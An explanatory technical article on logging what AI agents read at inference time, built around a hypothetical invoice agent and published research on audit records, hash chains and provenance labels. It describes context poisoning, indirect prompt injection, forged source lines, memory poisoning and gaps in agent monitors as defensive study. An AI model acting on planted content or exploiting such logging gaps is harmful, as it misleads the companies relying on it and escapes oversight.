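# Monitoring what AI agents read at inference time to detect scope creep and context poisoning

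## What enters an agent's context, and why a log of API calls misses it

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and carries out the actions the model outputs, such as searching a folder, opening an email, changing a record or approving a payment. A company can monitor an agent as it monitors other software, by logging every call to a tool or an API (the interface through which one program uses another). This tool-call log records the tool's name, the arguments and the time, but not the text the model had received when it generated the call. That text guides the agent's actions, and some of it can come from people who have no authority to direct the agent.

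Monitoring at inference time fills the gap with a context log, which records the pieces of text the model received at each call, where each piece came from, and what the software did to it on the way. This log helps with two problems, scope creep and context poisoning. Scope creep occurs when an agent's access, or what it actually reads, grows beyond what its task needs. Context poisoning occurs when false or hostile content enters the agent's context and the model then relies on it.

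### One step of an agent

Apart from what it learned in training, a model has only its context window to work from: all the text and images it receives in one call. To say that an agent "read" a document means no more than that the document was in that window. The program around the model, the harness, fills the window. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, count as harness all the code that runs between model calls. OpenAI, in an account of its coding agent Codex, puts the following loop at the heart of every agent:

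1. The harness assembles the prompt. It puts together the standing instructions, the descriptions of the available tools, the user's message and whatever history it has kept. In Codex, as InfoQ (2026) explains, the result is a single structured data object that the harness sends to the model's API.
2. The model answers. The answer may contain reasoning, a request for a tool with its arguments, or a closing message to the user.
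3. If the model asked for a tool, the harness runs it. The model opens no files itself; it produces text that names a tool, and the harness acts on that text or refuses.
4. The harness adds the request and the tool's result to the prompt and calls the model again. The loop stops when the model returns its closing message.

The prompt therefore grows with every step. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* points out that when the user sends a follow-up message, the next prompt includes the whole history, including tool calls and their outputs. OpenAI notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it answers the user once, which could exhaust the context window, since the window has to hold both the model's input and its output. Many harnesses then use compaction, which replaces older parts of the context with a shorter summary. The text behind an action under investigation may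 thus have entered the context one step earlier or forty steps earlier, and may survive only as half a sentence in a summary.

### Who can write to the window

A hypothetical company uses an agent to match supplier invoices to purchase orders. When an invoice arrives by email, the agent reads it, searches the company's purchasing documents for the order number, compares quantities and prices, and either approves the payment or passes the invoice to a clerk. The company's rule is to pay for goods only after its own warehouse has filed a receipt for them.

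Even this modest agent takes in text from eight sorts of source.

| Source | Who can write to it | In the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (standing instructions) | The vendor or the company's developers | The matching procedure and the receipt rule |
| Instruction files that the harness loads every time | Anyone with edit rights to the files | A file of approval limits |
| Tool descriptions | The developers; for outside tools, whoever runs them | Descriptions of the mailbox, search and payment tools |
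| The request | An employee or a scheduler | An order to process today's invoices |
| Retrieved documents | Everyone who can save a file where the search tool looks | Orders, warehouse receipts, supplier uploads |
| Other tool results | Whoever supplies the data behind the tool | The invoice email, written by the supplier |
| History and summaries | The model; in a shared thread, every participant | Running notes on the invoices so far |
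| Persistent memory (notes kept for later sessions) | The agent, out of anything it read before | A note that one supplier ships in two parts |

The left-hand column is fairly standard. Anthropic lists system instructions, tools, external data and message history as parts of the context. Real Python, describing coding agents, adds instruction files and says that the vendor typically sets the system prompt. Security people care about the middle column. MITRE, a US non-profit, catalogues attacks on AI systems in ATLAS, and several entries describe ways to get content into the context window. An attacker can save a document where an agent's tool will pick it up, worded so that common queries find it (MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*), or alter the description or output of a tool the agent already uses (MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*). In a service with shared threads, one participant's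 message can change what the agent does for the others (MITRE's *Thread*).

The agent writes its own memory, but outsiders can supply the words that enter its context from this source. MITRE's *Memory* explains that ordinary conversation controls what is stored, so text that the agent mistakes for conversation can add to it. Companies have already tried this for advertising. Microsoft (2026) found "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages with hidden instructions telling the reader's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first.

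User messages, retrieved content, tool outputs and earlier memories all share a single context window, with nothing to isolate one source from another. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a study of attacks on agents' memory, lists this as a vulnerability in its own right. A harness can mark where each segment (a piece of the context with a single origin) begins and ends, but the model may still give a supplier's sentence the weight of a developer's. Even the developer's security rules may work only as advice. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of instruction files in which 84–96% of such rules had no matching control in the harness. The invoice agent's receipt rule is also only advice, because it is in the system prompt and nothing in the payment tool enforces it.

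### Two runs with the same calls

Suppose the tool-call log shows these three lines (all names and figures here are illustrative):

```
read_email(id=8812)
search_documents(query="PO-1180")
approve_payment(invoice="INV-4471", order="PO-1180", amount=18400)
```

In run A, the search returned the purchase order for 40 pumps and the warehouse's receipt for 40 pumps. The three documents matched, so the agent correctly approved the payment.

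In run B, the warehouse has filed nothing. The search returns the purchase order and a "delivery confirmation" for 40 pumps, which the supplier uploaded through a portal to a folder that the search tool also covers. The agent approves the payment. Its calls and their arguments are the same as in run A, but the company has paid with only the supplier's claim that the pumps were delivered. Run B breaks the rule even if the supplier was honest and the pumps are on their way.

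An auditor could rerun the search, but it would return whatever the folder holds at that point. The warehouse may have filed its receipt by then, or the supplier may have removed its upload, so the new results could make run B look fine or run A look suspicious. Storing the tool results along with the calls, as some logs do, is a better fix and would distinguish run A from run B. That is still only part of a context log, because it omits anything that arrives without a tool call (instruction files, memories, summaries) and doesn't show what the harness cut from a result before the model received it.

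*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes a similar case at a help desk. An agent is asked to find out why a user named Bob cannot log in. The support logs it reads include an entry from a phishing address that claims Bob is a verified administrator and should get elevated privileges for a login test. The agent then runs the ordinary command that adds Bob to the administrators' group. A human administrator might run the same command routinely, and only the log entry shows what was wrong with it. The agent also stores a note that Bob has admin rights, which is now true, and because of that note it trusts Bob's requests more in a later session.

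Datadog, which sells monitoring software, encountered the problem in its own agents. Levine, Lejeail and Mooney report in *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents* that application logs may record an agent's final API call but not the prompt, retrieved content or tool result that led to it. They don't give a count of how often this happened, and they recommend a Datadog product as the remedy. The observation needs little proof, though, because it follows from what such logs record.

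Shah and Kathrotia measured this gap in 240 scripted multi-step runs. Half were clean, and half had a fault from one of six families, including injected text with a forged origin, user constraints lost in compaction, and approvals reused after a rollback. A log of tool calls alone caught 16.7% of the faulty runs, with no false alarms. Their full design, which records every transfer of content into and out of the context, memory and environment, caught 98.3%, also with no false alarms. However, they wrote both the faults and the detector, and they chose faults that occur between tool calls, which a tool-call log has little chance of catching. The 16.7% is therefore good evidence that the blind spot exists, but little evidence of how many real agent failures such a log would miss.

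A log of the model's context can also miss actions taken outside the model. Levine and colleagues describe a malicious add-on for the coding agent Claude Code that ran a command to fetch the user's access token and sent it to an attacker while the harness was still preparing the prompt. They report that the model later refused to run the add-on, but the token had already been sent. A log of what the model received and answered would show only the refusal. Whoever monitors the agent therefore needs both a context log and a record of actions, and has to be able to join the two.

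Buyers of monitoring software should also check what a vendor means by "context". The logging framework in *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) records the agent's outbound calls to databases, files and web services in its "contextual" part, and the prompts in its "cognitive" part.

### Scope creep and its four sets

Complaints that an agent "has access to too much" tend to run together four different sets of data:

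- **Granted (G):** everything the agent's credentials would let it open. The invoice agent can open the whole finance drive, because that was the easiest permission to give.
- **Reached (R):** what its tools open during a run. In one run the search tool opens twelve files that mention the order number (an illustrative figure, like those that follow).
- **Read (C):** what enters the context. The search tool returns passages from four of the twelve, which together with the invoice makes five documents.
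- **Needed (N):** what the task requires. Here that is the invoice, the order and the warehouse receipt.

The two extra documents are a rival supplier's price list and an overtime sheet with the names and pay of warehouse staff. Neither caused harm in this run, and the tool-call log records one search with a sensible query.

Scope creep can occur in permissions, when the part of G outside N grows, or in reading, when the part of C outside N grows. Either can happen without the other. A new connector to the personnel system widens G even if the agent keeps reading the same five documents. Changing the search tool to return ten passages instead of four widens C without changing the agent's permissions. A wide G also increases the damage that context poisoning can do, because a misled agent can fetch anything in G.

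R and C also differ. Eight of the twelve files in the example never reached the model, so they cannot have influenced the decision to pay, though a privacy officer may still want to know that a tool opened them. Memories and instruction files, by contrast, enter C even though no tool opened them during the run.

Each set has a different source. Permission settings give G, and the access logs of tools and file stores give R. Levine and colleagues note that an inventory of agents shows what an agent can access but not how it used that access. C requires a context log. No log records N, so someone has to write it down. Levine and colleagues advise teams to define which classes of data they expect each agent to process. They mention an agent that grades incident summaries and so normally reads security details that would be out of place in another workflow. N can also change from one task to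 the next. If a supplier disputes the price on an invoice, the contract belongs in N for that invoice only.

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, has published a principle it calls least agency. In Aikido's summary, agents should get only the minimum autonomy that safe, bounded tasks require. The principle covers actions as well as data, but the company still has to do the hard work of defining that minimum for each task.

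### Two kinds of context poisoning

Context poisoning occurs when a model relies on false or hostile content in its context. The content can get there in two ways, and people who use the term often mean only one of them.

Security bodies mostly use "context poisoning" to mean content that an attacker planted. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* describes adversaries who manipulate an agent's context, through its memory or the conversation thread, to influence what it answers or does. OWASP (2025) lists "Memory & Context Poisoning" as item ASI06 among the ten main risks of agentic applications. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* summarises the item as adversaries poisoning document stores, memory or context windows. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) paraphrases it as persistent corruption of agent memory that influences future decisions. That wording would cover an honest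 mistake, but the three routes the paper lists all start from a malicious agent or malicious data.

OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), by a co-lead of the ASI06 entry, stresses that the system keeps trusting malicious content after first reading it. Its example is a flaw that Cisco's researchers found in Claude Code. A developer copied a code repository and let the agent install its missing packages. The malicious payload moved from there into the agent's persistent memory and, through the system prompt, into later sessions and other projects. Anthropic closed that route by removing user memories from the system prompt.

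Planting a command in what an agent reads, such as a hidden line on a web page telling it to forward its files, is called indirect prompt injection. Planted content can also be plain false information, which MITRE's entry on planted documents allows for. The supplier's "delivery confirmation" in run B is an example if the supplier made it up. A filter that looks for hidden instructions would find none in it.

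Engineers who build agents often use "context poisoning" for errors that involve no attacker. Breunig's *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents* (2025) defines it as a hallucination or other error that enters the context and is then referenced repeatedly. His example is a Gemini model playing Pokémon whose context retained false information about the state of the game. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Production*, Bhavsar's later guide for the monitoring vendor Splunk, keeps the same definition. Suppose the invoice agent reads a warehouse receipt that lists 14 pumps, but the model misreads this as 40 and writes "40 received" in its running notes. Twenty steps later, the harness has dropped the receipt to save room, and the model approves the full payment based on the note.

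One term can cover both planted text and the agent's own errors because they cause the same damage, a payment based on false information. But they have to be detected differently. A log that records where text came from can show that a supplier wrote the decisive document. The agent's own error passes a check on sources because the agent is a trusted source, so somebody has to compare the note with the receipt. If the model summarises a planted document, the summary is attributed to the agent, and the planted text looks like the agent's own work unless the harness has kept a link to the original.

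Training-data poisoning sounds similar to context poisoning, but it changes the model itself, before the company ever runs it. Its effects can appear even when the context is clean, and no context log will reveal the cause. Context poisoning leaves the model unchanged, so if the harness removes the poisoned segment, along with every summary and memory made from it, the next call starts clean.

An overlong context can do harm even when everything in it is true. Breunig calls this distraction and distinguishes it from poisoning. He cites a study by the software company Databricks in which the correctness of one large open model began to fall at around 32,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models count text), well before its context window was full. Lockwood quotes a test by the database company Chroma in which 18 models became less reliable as the input got longer. These were models from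 2024 and 2025, and the thresholds have probably changed since. The distinction doesn't depend on the thresholds, because shortening the context fixes distraction, but even a short context can be thoroughly poisoned.

The line between context poisoning and the agent's own errors is less clear. Breunig also reports an experiment in which Microsoft and Salesforce researchers gave models a task in instalments instead of all at once, and scores dropped by 39% on average. The models had guessed early, and their wrong guesses stayed in the context and influenced the final answer. Breunig classifies this as contradictory context ("clash"), but by the definition above it is context poisoning caused by the model's own output.

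### Presence and influence

A context log shows that a segment was in the window when the model answered, but not whether it affected the answer.

In run C of the invoice agent, the search returns the warehouse's receipt and the supplier's upload together, and the agent approves the payment. It may have relied on the receipt, or on the upload, or it may have approved because the invoice looked like the last fifty. The log is the same in all three cases. An agent can also read hostile text without acting on it. On InjecAgent, an older benchmark cited by Shah and Kathrotia, one agent followed the instructions hidden in the text it read in about a quarter of the test cases. An alarm that treated every hidden instruction as a successful attack would have been wrong in the other three quarters. Finding out how a segment affected the agent's decision takes an experiment, such as repeating the call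 without it.

Finding that a document was absent from the context is more useful than finding that it was present. If the warehouse receipt was never in the context, in full or in summary, the approval cannot have been based on it. A reviewer can therefore fault run B from the context log without working out how the model interpreted the supplier's upload. Rules of the form "do not do this without having read that" can be checked from the log alone, so a company that wants to monitor its agents would benefit from writing its rules that way where it can.

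In one known case, a model can act on text that appears neither in the harness's request nor in a context log made from that request. To save time, the server that runs a model can keep its intermediate calculations for text it has already processed (the KV cache) and reuse them in the next call. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of seven families of open-weight models in which the harness had abandoned a line of work and removed its text from the request, but the server still held the cached calculations. In 25 of 63 cases, the leftover state changed a protected decision. Rebuilding the cache fixed the fault every time. Shah and Kathrotia expect the fault mainly in sessions that the server keeps open over many turns.

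## What to record each time content enters or is rewritten

The simplest context log is a copy of every request the harness sends to the model. It shows whether the warehouse receipt was in the context when the invoice agent approved a payment. It can't show who wrote a given sentence or what a summary left out, because the harness merges and shortens its material before sending the request. It also wastes storage, since a forty-step run could store the same email forty times.

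Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness write a record earlier, whenever it moves content between any of four stores. The first is the working context, which is the prompt and the server's cached calculations for it. The second is the session history, the full transcript of a run, which the harness keeps outside the prompt. The other two are persistent memory and the environment, which is everything the agent acts on, such as mailboxes, files and the payment system. They count eight such transfers, each with an audit point that specifies what the harness should record and what someone can check from it. The audit log and the list of approvals in force go into a separate store that the agent cannot change.

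### The eight transfers

An observation adds part of the environment to the context, such as the supplier's email or the passages a search returned. It can bring in unchecked text, such as a hidden instruction or a made-up delivery confirmation.

During context assembly, the harness adds instruction files, tool descriptions and recalled memories without a tool call. An outdated file of approval limits would enter at this stage, as would a tool description that the tool's operator changed overnight. Shah and Kathrotia also want the harness to record which control, if any, enforces each rule in an instruction file. The entry for the invoice agent's receipt rule would be "none", so an auditor could find the weakness before it cost the company anything.

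Compaction can drop an instruction. Suppose a clerk tells the agent in the morning to hold all payments on PO-1180 until a credit note arrives. If the afternoon's summary omits this, the instruction is no longer in the prompt and the agent may pay.

A memory write stores an entry for later sessions, and it can store a planted claim as easily as a sound one. Consolidation then merges and rewrites entries from several runs, which can preserve a claim but drop its source or the limits on its use, a fault known as authority collapse. For example, "The supplier says its deliveries are complete" might become "this supplier's deliveries are complete".

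An action, such as approving a payment, changes the environment. The agent may lack authority for it, or may reuse an approval that a person gave for one payment only. When an agent delegates, it hands a task and part of the context to a sub-agent with its own context window. The parent agent can pass on more access than the task needs, and any error in what the sub-agent returns enters the parent's context.

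Rollback, which restores an earlier state after something goes wrong, can be incomplete. The harness might undo a batch of mismatched invoices but leave the notes the agent saved to memory while matching them, so the next session would start from conclusions the company thought it had withdrawn. The leftover server cache described earlier is another example.

A fault at one transfer often feeds the next. A very long email triggers compaction early, the summary misstates a quantity, and a memory write turns the misstatement into a stored fact. The records therefore have to link up, and each has to include enough for a check:

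| Transfer | What the harness records | Check without a model call | Check with a model call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Source, labels and content hash of each segment; the tool call that produced it | Do the labels carry over to later uses? | None |
| Context assembly | Hashes of instruction files, tool descriptions and recalled memories; the control behind each rule; which memories it admitted | Do the hashes match? Do the memories' labels satisfy the policy? | None |
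| Compaction | Identifiers and user constraints kept or dropped; hash of the full transcript and a pointer to it | Are the identifiers still there? | Do the constraints survive? |
| Memory write | Source segments with hashes and labels; the writer; the entry's authority; the result of any verification | Does the entry come from an allowed source? | How much authority should it have? |
| Consolidation | Source entries and hashes; authority; which entries it replaced or revoked | Are lineage and revocations intact? | How much authority should the result have? |
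| Action | Tool and arguments; lineage and labels of the inputs; approval and its number of uses; time | Do policy and permissions allow it? | What would the action do? |
| Rollback | Snapshots of environment, transcript and memory; matching cache on the server; effects already committed | Do the identifiers match? | None |
| Delegation | Task, inputs, labels and permissions passed on; the result returned | Does the sub-agent have only permissions its parent has? | None |

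The harness has to write these records when the transfer happens. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, points out that without provenance recorded when each entry is written, an auditor can inspect only the current contents of memory and has to guess which entry led to a past action.

### The common record format

All eight transfers use one record type with six fields:

1. **Position.** The type of transfer, the session and step, the hash of the previous record, and a timestamp from the harness.
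2. **Authority.** The component that acted (harness, model, sub-agent or user), the person or body responsible, and the permission in force. If a person approved something, this field holds the approval's identifier and how many times the agent has used it.
3. **Inputs.** The identifier, content hash and labels of every segment that went into the transfer.
4. **Outputs.** The same for every segment that came out, with pointers to any full text in a backing store.
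5. **Checks.** Each check with its result, marked as deterministic or model-based. User constraints still in force and details specific to the transfer also go here.
6. **State.** For actions and rollbacks, the snapshots of environment, transcript and memory, tied to the cache and session on the inference server. If the server hides its cache, the harness writes a flag saying so.

Each segment has a trust label and a sensitivity label. Fields 3 and 4 connect the records into a graph, because the output of one transfer is the input of another. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of agent tracing, explains that a list in time order is not enough because it can record what happened without showing whether a memory influenced a tool call.

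The timestamps and approvals fill a gap that Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) found in public collections of recorded agent runs. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, they replayed the runs through a monitor that tests rules such as "no payment without an earlier approval". The recordings rarely included approvals and never included times, so in practice the monitor flagged risky types of action whether or not anyone had approved them. On the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, it flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove the general point, which they admit is not deep. If the relevant records all lack a field that a rule depends on, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many events the log contains.

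### One complete record

Here is the record for the moment the invoice agent reads email 8812. All values are illustrative, and the hashes are shortened.

```
(i)   transfer         observation
      session, step    ap-0731, 1
      previous_record  sha256:9f2c...71ab
      time             2026-10-07T09:14:03.218Z

(ii)  component        harness
      principal        accounts payable department
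      authorization    capability=mailbox.read, approval=none, uses=0

(iii) input            mail-8812
        source         external email, invoices mailbox
        hash           sha256:4be0...c93d
        trust          outside party
        sensitivity    commercial

(iv)  output           seg-0014
        source         external email, invoices mailbox
        hash           sha256:a17d...02f6
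        trust          outside party
        sensitivity    commercial
        full_text      store/ap-0731/seg-0014

(v)   check            result answers call-01: pass (deterministic)
      check            labels copied to output: pass (deterministic)
      obligations      warehouse receipt before payment
      detail           call-01 = read_email(id=8812)
                       formatting removed, quoted thread cut (2310 chars)

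(vi)  state            not applicable (neither action nor rollback)
```

The input is the email as the mail server delivered it, and the output is the text that entered the context. Their hashes differ because the harness removed the formatting and cut the quoted thread. If the supplier had written "the other 20 pumps follow next week" in that thread, the model would not have received it, but someone reading a log of raw tool results would wrongly conclude that it had.

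The harness can use the obligation in field (v) later in the run, when the agent asks to approve the payment. It searches the earlier outputs for a segment whose source is the warehouse system. It finds one in run A but not in run B, so it can stop run B's payment before the money leaves.

The record contains none of the model's reasoning, and designers disagree about whether it should. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a graph that includes the agent's goals, reasoning and decisions, because an auditor who sees only that a file was deleted can't tell whether the user ordered it or a poisoned document caused it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) leaves out the reasoning because its form changes between model providers and versions, it raises privacy problems, and some providers' contracts may forbid logging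 it. Shah and Kathrotia have harness code write every record because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The reasoning is unnecessary for the receipt rule. It could give an investigator leads in a harder case, but it shouldn't count as proof.

### Content hashes and hash chains

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 64 hexadecimal digits. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. An auditor can therefore hash the stored copy of the email and compare the result with the recorded hash to confirm that the model received the same text.

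A hash can't recover text the company has deleted, and it won't match the hash of a paraphrase. It can also leak what a segment says, because anyone who suspects that the segment says "approved" can hash that word and compare. For fixed identifiers, Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes, which an outsider can't compute without the key.

Hash chaining can reveal edits to the log. Each record includes the hash of the record before it, so if someone edits record 5, its hash no longer matches the one in record 6. However, someone who can rewrite the whole store could edit record 5 and recompute every later hash. This can be detected only if a later hash is stored where they can't change it, or if each record has a signature they can't forge. Shah and Kathrotia exclude both a compromised harness and an operator who can rewrite the store from their threat model.

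Bindschaedler and colleagues tested how much each layer of protection adds by tampering with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions. The hash chain alone caught every reordering and nine out of ten edits and deletions, missing only those at the last event, which has no successor to hold its hash. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a similar gap in another design, where deletions from the end of the log go unnoticed because nothing records how long the chain should be. Flight Recorder closes the gap by sealing every 100 events under a joint hash.

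The chain also missed every fork, in which the operator keeps two internally consistent versions of the log. To catch forks, Bindschaedler and colleagues publish the joint hashes on a public blockchain, at a projected $2.30 per 100,000 events. That makes sense for a dispute between companies that don't trust each other's servers. The team considers a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audit.

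AEGIS (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) combines such a log with a firewall. It scans the arguments of each tool call, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes each decision to a signed, hash-chained trail. It blocked all 48 attacks in a suite its developers assembled, and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls. Its trail meets the highest level on Nian and colleagues' four-level scale (no protection, append-only, hash-chained, signed), but two of AEGIS's three developers also worked on that scale, so the rating isn't independent.

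Both systems mainly record tool calls. Flight Recorder also stores hashes of the sources an agent retrieved, but as Shah and Kathrotia note, neither system records compaction, consolidation or the state of the inference server. A company could reuse the systems' way of protecting records, but would still have to add most of what a context log needs to contain.

A chain can't reveal an event that the harness never recorded. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, and AEGIS misses calls that bypass its client software. Shah and Kathrotia also leave an attacker able to steer the agent onto a channel that the harness doesn't log, or to flood the log with events. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording missing events as trace failures so that gaps stay visible. A harness can find some gaps by checking, before it sends a request, that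 every part of the prompt belongs to a recorded segment.

### Why the harness must attach the source label

The harness can identify the source of content from the call it made to fetch it. A monitor that took the source from the text instead would attribute a supplier's claim to the warehouse if the supplier's email contained the line "Source: warehouse system, verified".

Kekatos and colleagues found that a single planted line defeated a naive provenance check on 94–99% of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. The planted line stopped working when they tied provenance to the lookup that had produced the data, and this change did not make the check miss more attacks or flag more harmless runs. They tested both checks on replays of old recordings, so no attacker had a chance to adapt to the better one.

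The tool's name is not precise enough to use as a source label. In run B, one search returns the purchase order and the supplier's upload from the same folder. If the harness labels both "document search", someone reading the log can't tell them apart. The harness has to get the name of whoever saved each file from the file store, and split a result into several segments when its parts have different authors. A sender's address is text that the sender supplied, so unless the mail server has authenticated it, the label should be "outside party" and not the supplier's name.

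The harness also has to preserve trust labels when it rewrites content. The cautious rule is to give a summary the lowest trust label among its inputs. But then one supplier email makes the whole summary untrusted, and after a few rounds of compaction the label no longer distinguishes trusted content from untrusted. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted turns separately or tracking the source of each claim. A harness can also avoid the problem by replacing old observations with placeholders instead of summarising them.

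### Checks with and without a model

Most of the checks in the table compare strings. The gateway in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents on server clusters, stores a hash of each tool's description when the company approves the tool. Comparing it with a hash of the current description shows whether the description has changed since. After a compaction, the harness can search the summary for every order number and amount that was in the original. These comparisons always give the same result for the same text, and hidden instructions can't influence them.

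Comparisons that only check whether details such as order numbers survive a rewrite miss changes in meaning. Suppose "hold PO-1180 until the credit note arrives" becomes "PO-1180: credit note outstanding". The comparison passes because the order number is still there, but the instruction to hold payment is gone. The harness needs a model to detect that change, and also to judge how much authority a new memory should have.

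*Authenticated Workflows* (2026) reports that custom deterministic checks take 30–400 microseconds and language model checks take 150–500 milliseconds, hundreds to thousands of times longer. The model can also be wrong, and it reads the same untrusted text as the agent, so an attacker can include instructions for it in that text.

Shah and Kathrotia try to limit that risk at compaction. Before any outside text enters the context, the harness extracts the user's constraints from trusted turns and pins them in a list. After each compaction, a model judges only whether each listed constraint still holds in the summary, and a fixed rule blocks or repairs the summary if a constraint is missing. Planted text can't alter the list, but it can still be in the summary and could influence the model's judgment. Saving the model's prompt and answer lets an auditor discover this, but only afterwards.

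Checking whether a stored claim is true is mostly an open problem. A coding agent can sometimes run a test before it saves a lesson to memory, but the invoice agent can at best compare the claim "this supplier ships in two parts" with the warehouse's records.

### The 240-run test

Shah and Kathrotia ran their test on a harness layer that they wrote in Python to cover all eight transfers. The 120 clean runs were not trivial, since they included approved privileged actions, compactions, consolidations, delegations and proper rollbacks. The six fault families had 20 runs each:

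- hidden instructions in an observation, with a forged source inside the text
- a user constraint lost in compaction, either outright or through paraphrase
- authority collapse during consolidation
- an approval reused after a rollback
- a rollback that left the server's cache in place
- a sub-agent that exceeded its permissions or mishandled untrusted data

They then compared what a detector could find using four kinds of record. OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for tracing software, and each of its "spans" describes one operation.

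| Record | Faulty runs caught | Clean runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call log | 16.7% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| OpenTelemetry-style spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Transfer records, deterministic checks only | 91.7% | 0.0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, full schema | 98.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% |

The spans did badly on clean runs because they held no lasting record of approvals, so the detector flagged privileged actions that someone had approved. The problem was missing fields, not the span format. Shah and Kathrotia say a harness could send their own records as spans.

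The deterministic checks missed ten runs, all with constraints that had been paraphrased but kept every identifier. The full schema caught eight of them. That is encouraging for the model-based check, but ten runs is a tiny sample, and Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that nobody has measured the check's cost or its recall on real failures.

They also removed parts of the record to see how often the detector could still identify the step that caused the fault. Accuracy fell from 98.3% to 48.3% without segment lineage (fields iii and iv), to 65.0% without the authorization and cache data (ii and vi), and to 83.3% without the comparison of texts before and after a rewrite (part of v). A team that can't build everything at once might therefore start with lineage. However, the ranking depends on the mix of faults. Shah and Kathrotia chose to make each kind a sixth of the faulty runs, but in a real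 company one kind might be common and another might never occur.

The same choice affects the headline figures. The tool-call log caught 20 of the 120 faulty runs, exactly the size of one fault family. Without the rewrite comparison, the detector failed to locate the fault in another 20. We would expect these numbers if each kind of fault shows up in a particular field, so that a log with that field catches nearly all faults of that kind and a log without it catches almost none. The test therefore shows that the fields do the jobs Shah and Kathrotia designed them for, but not how the schema would handle faults they hadn't thought of. Even if the clean runs had been a random sample of real work, zero alarms in 120 would be consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 2.5%, or 25 alarms per thousand invoice runs.

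The delay and storage figures are more reliable because they depend less on the choice of faults. Over 20,000 calls, the median delay was 12.5–22.1 microseconds for seven of the transfer types and 81.6 microseconds for compaction, where the harness must compare texts. Records averaged 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers produces about half a megabyte of records. The delays cover only deterministic work, and the sizes exclude the full texts in the backing store. A check by a model would add a fraction of a second, thousands of times the delay of recording. An agent that works from screenshots would need hundreds of megabytes or more for a thousand transfers, because the harness can't fetch an old screen again and has to keep the image.

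No independent test of the schema appears to exist yet, and Shah and Kathrotia name live production systems as the next step. The rival graph design by Li and colleagues has no stronger support, since they tested it on four attack scenarios of their own. The nearest outside evidence comes from *TelemetrySuffBench*, for which Zhu and Pu (2026) generated 312 agent runs. In 216 of them, the agent picks a wrong reference early on and a later step uses it to change the wrong record. Zhu and Pu then asked five leading language models to find the step where the fault began.

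When the models saw only the fields that OpenTelemetry-style conventions cover, they detected nearly every failure but identified the right step at most 0.5% of the time. Detection was easy because a final check in each faulty run reported the wrong result, whereas nothing would report it in run B. Removing the data on where references came from also lowered accuracy, by amounts that varied widely between models. This supports recording lineage, although these runs are synthetic too. With the complete trace, the models' accuracy ranged from 33.8% to 97.2%, so even a full record may not help much if the company relies on the wrong model to read it.

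## Where to capture the record, and how to store it

A company that wrote its own invoice agent can build context recording into the harness. If it bought the agent, or its staff use Microsoft's Copilot, it usually can't change the harness and depends on the data the vendor exposes.

A company could copy a model request at four points along its path: the harness that builds it, the operating system of the machine that sends it, a gateway (a server that relays requests from many agents to model providers), and the provider that runs the model. Copies taken later show less about where the text came from, because the harness holds the supplier's email and the warehouse receipt as separate objects with known sources, while the request that reaches the provider contains them as passages in one long list of messages.

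### Inside the harness

AgentTrace, the logging framework by AlSayyad and colleagues, adds logging to a Python agent without changes to the agent's own code. At startup it replaces each chosen method of the agent with a wrapper, which does the following whenever the agent calls that method:

1. It logs a start event with the method's name, the time and a summary of the arguments.
2. It runs the original method.
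3. If the result includes a marked reasoning section, it logs that section separately.
4. It logs a completion event with the duration and a summary of the result, or an error event if the method failed.

AgentTrace also patches common libraries for web requests, databases and caches, so it records the agent's outside calls too.

The summaries can omit details that a context log should include. A summary of run B's search might show that the search returned two documents for PO-1180, but not that a supplier had written one of them. The design calls for raw prompts, but the stored records AlSayyad and colleagues describe hold excerpts of the model's reasoning and plans. A company that adopts such a framework should therefore check what the framework writes to disk.

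By design, AgentTrace also lets the agent continue when logging fails. That is sensible for debugging, but it would let the invoice agent approve a payment without leaving a record. For payments, a company would do better to have the harness refuse the action when it can't write the record. AlSayyad and colleagues describe AgentTrace's overhead as low but publish no measurements.

A more basic limit is that code inside the harness records only what passes through the harness. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single shell command can escape this logging. If the agent runs a script, the harness logs "execute script" but not the files the script opens. The paper also calls such logging brittle, because agent frameworks change often and the logging code has to change with them.

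### At the operating system

Zheng and colleagues' AgentSight instead records the agent from outside, using eBPF, which runs small, verified programs inside the operating system's kernel. Requests to a model provider are encrypted in transit, so AgentSight attaches probes to the encryption and decryption functions in libraries such as OpenSSL and copies the plain text there. Other probes record when the agent or any program it started launches a process, opens a file or makes a network connection.

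AgentSight then links actions to model responses using the process tree, timing (an action within 100–500 milliseconds of a response), and matching text, such as a filename that appears in both the response and the next file access. A second language model reads the combined trace and judges whether it looks suspicious.

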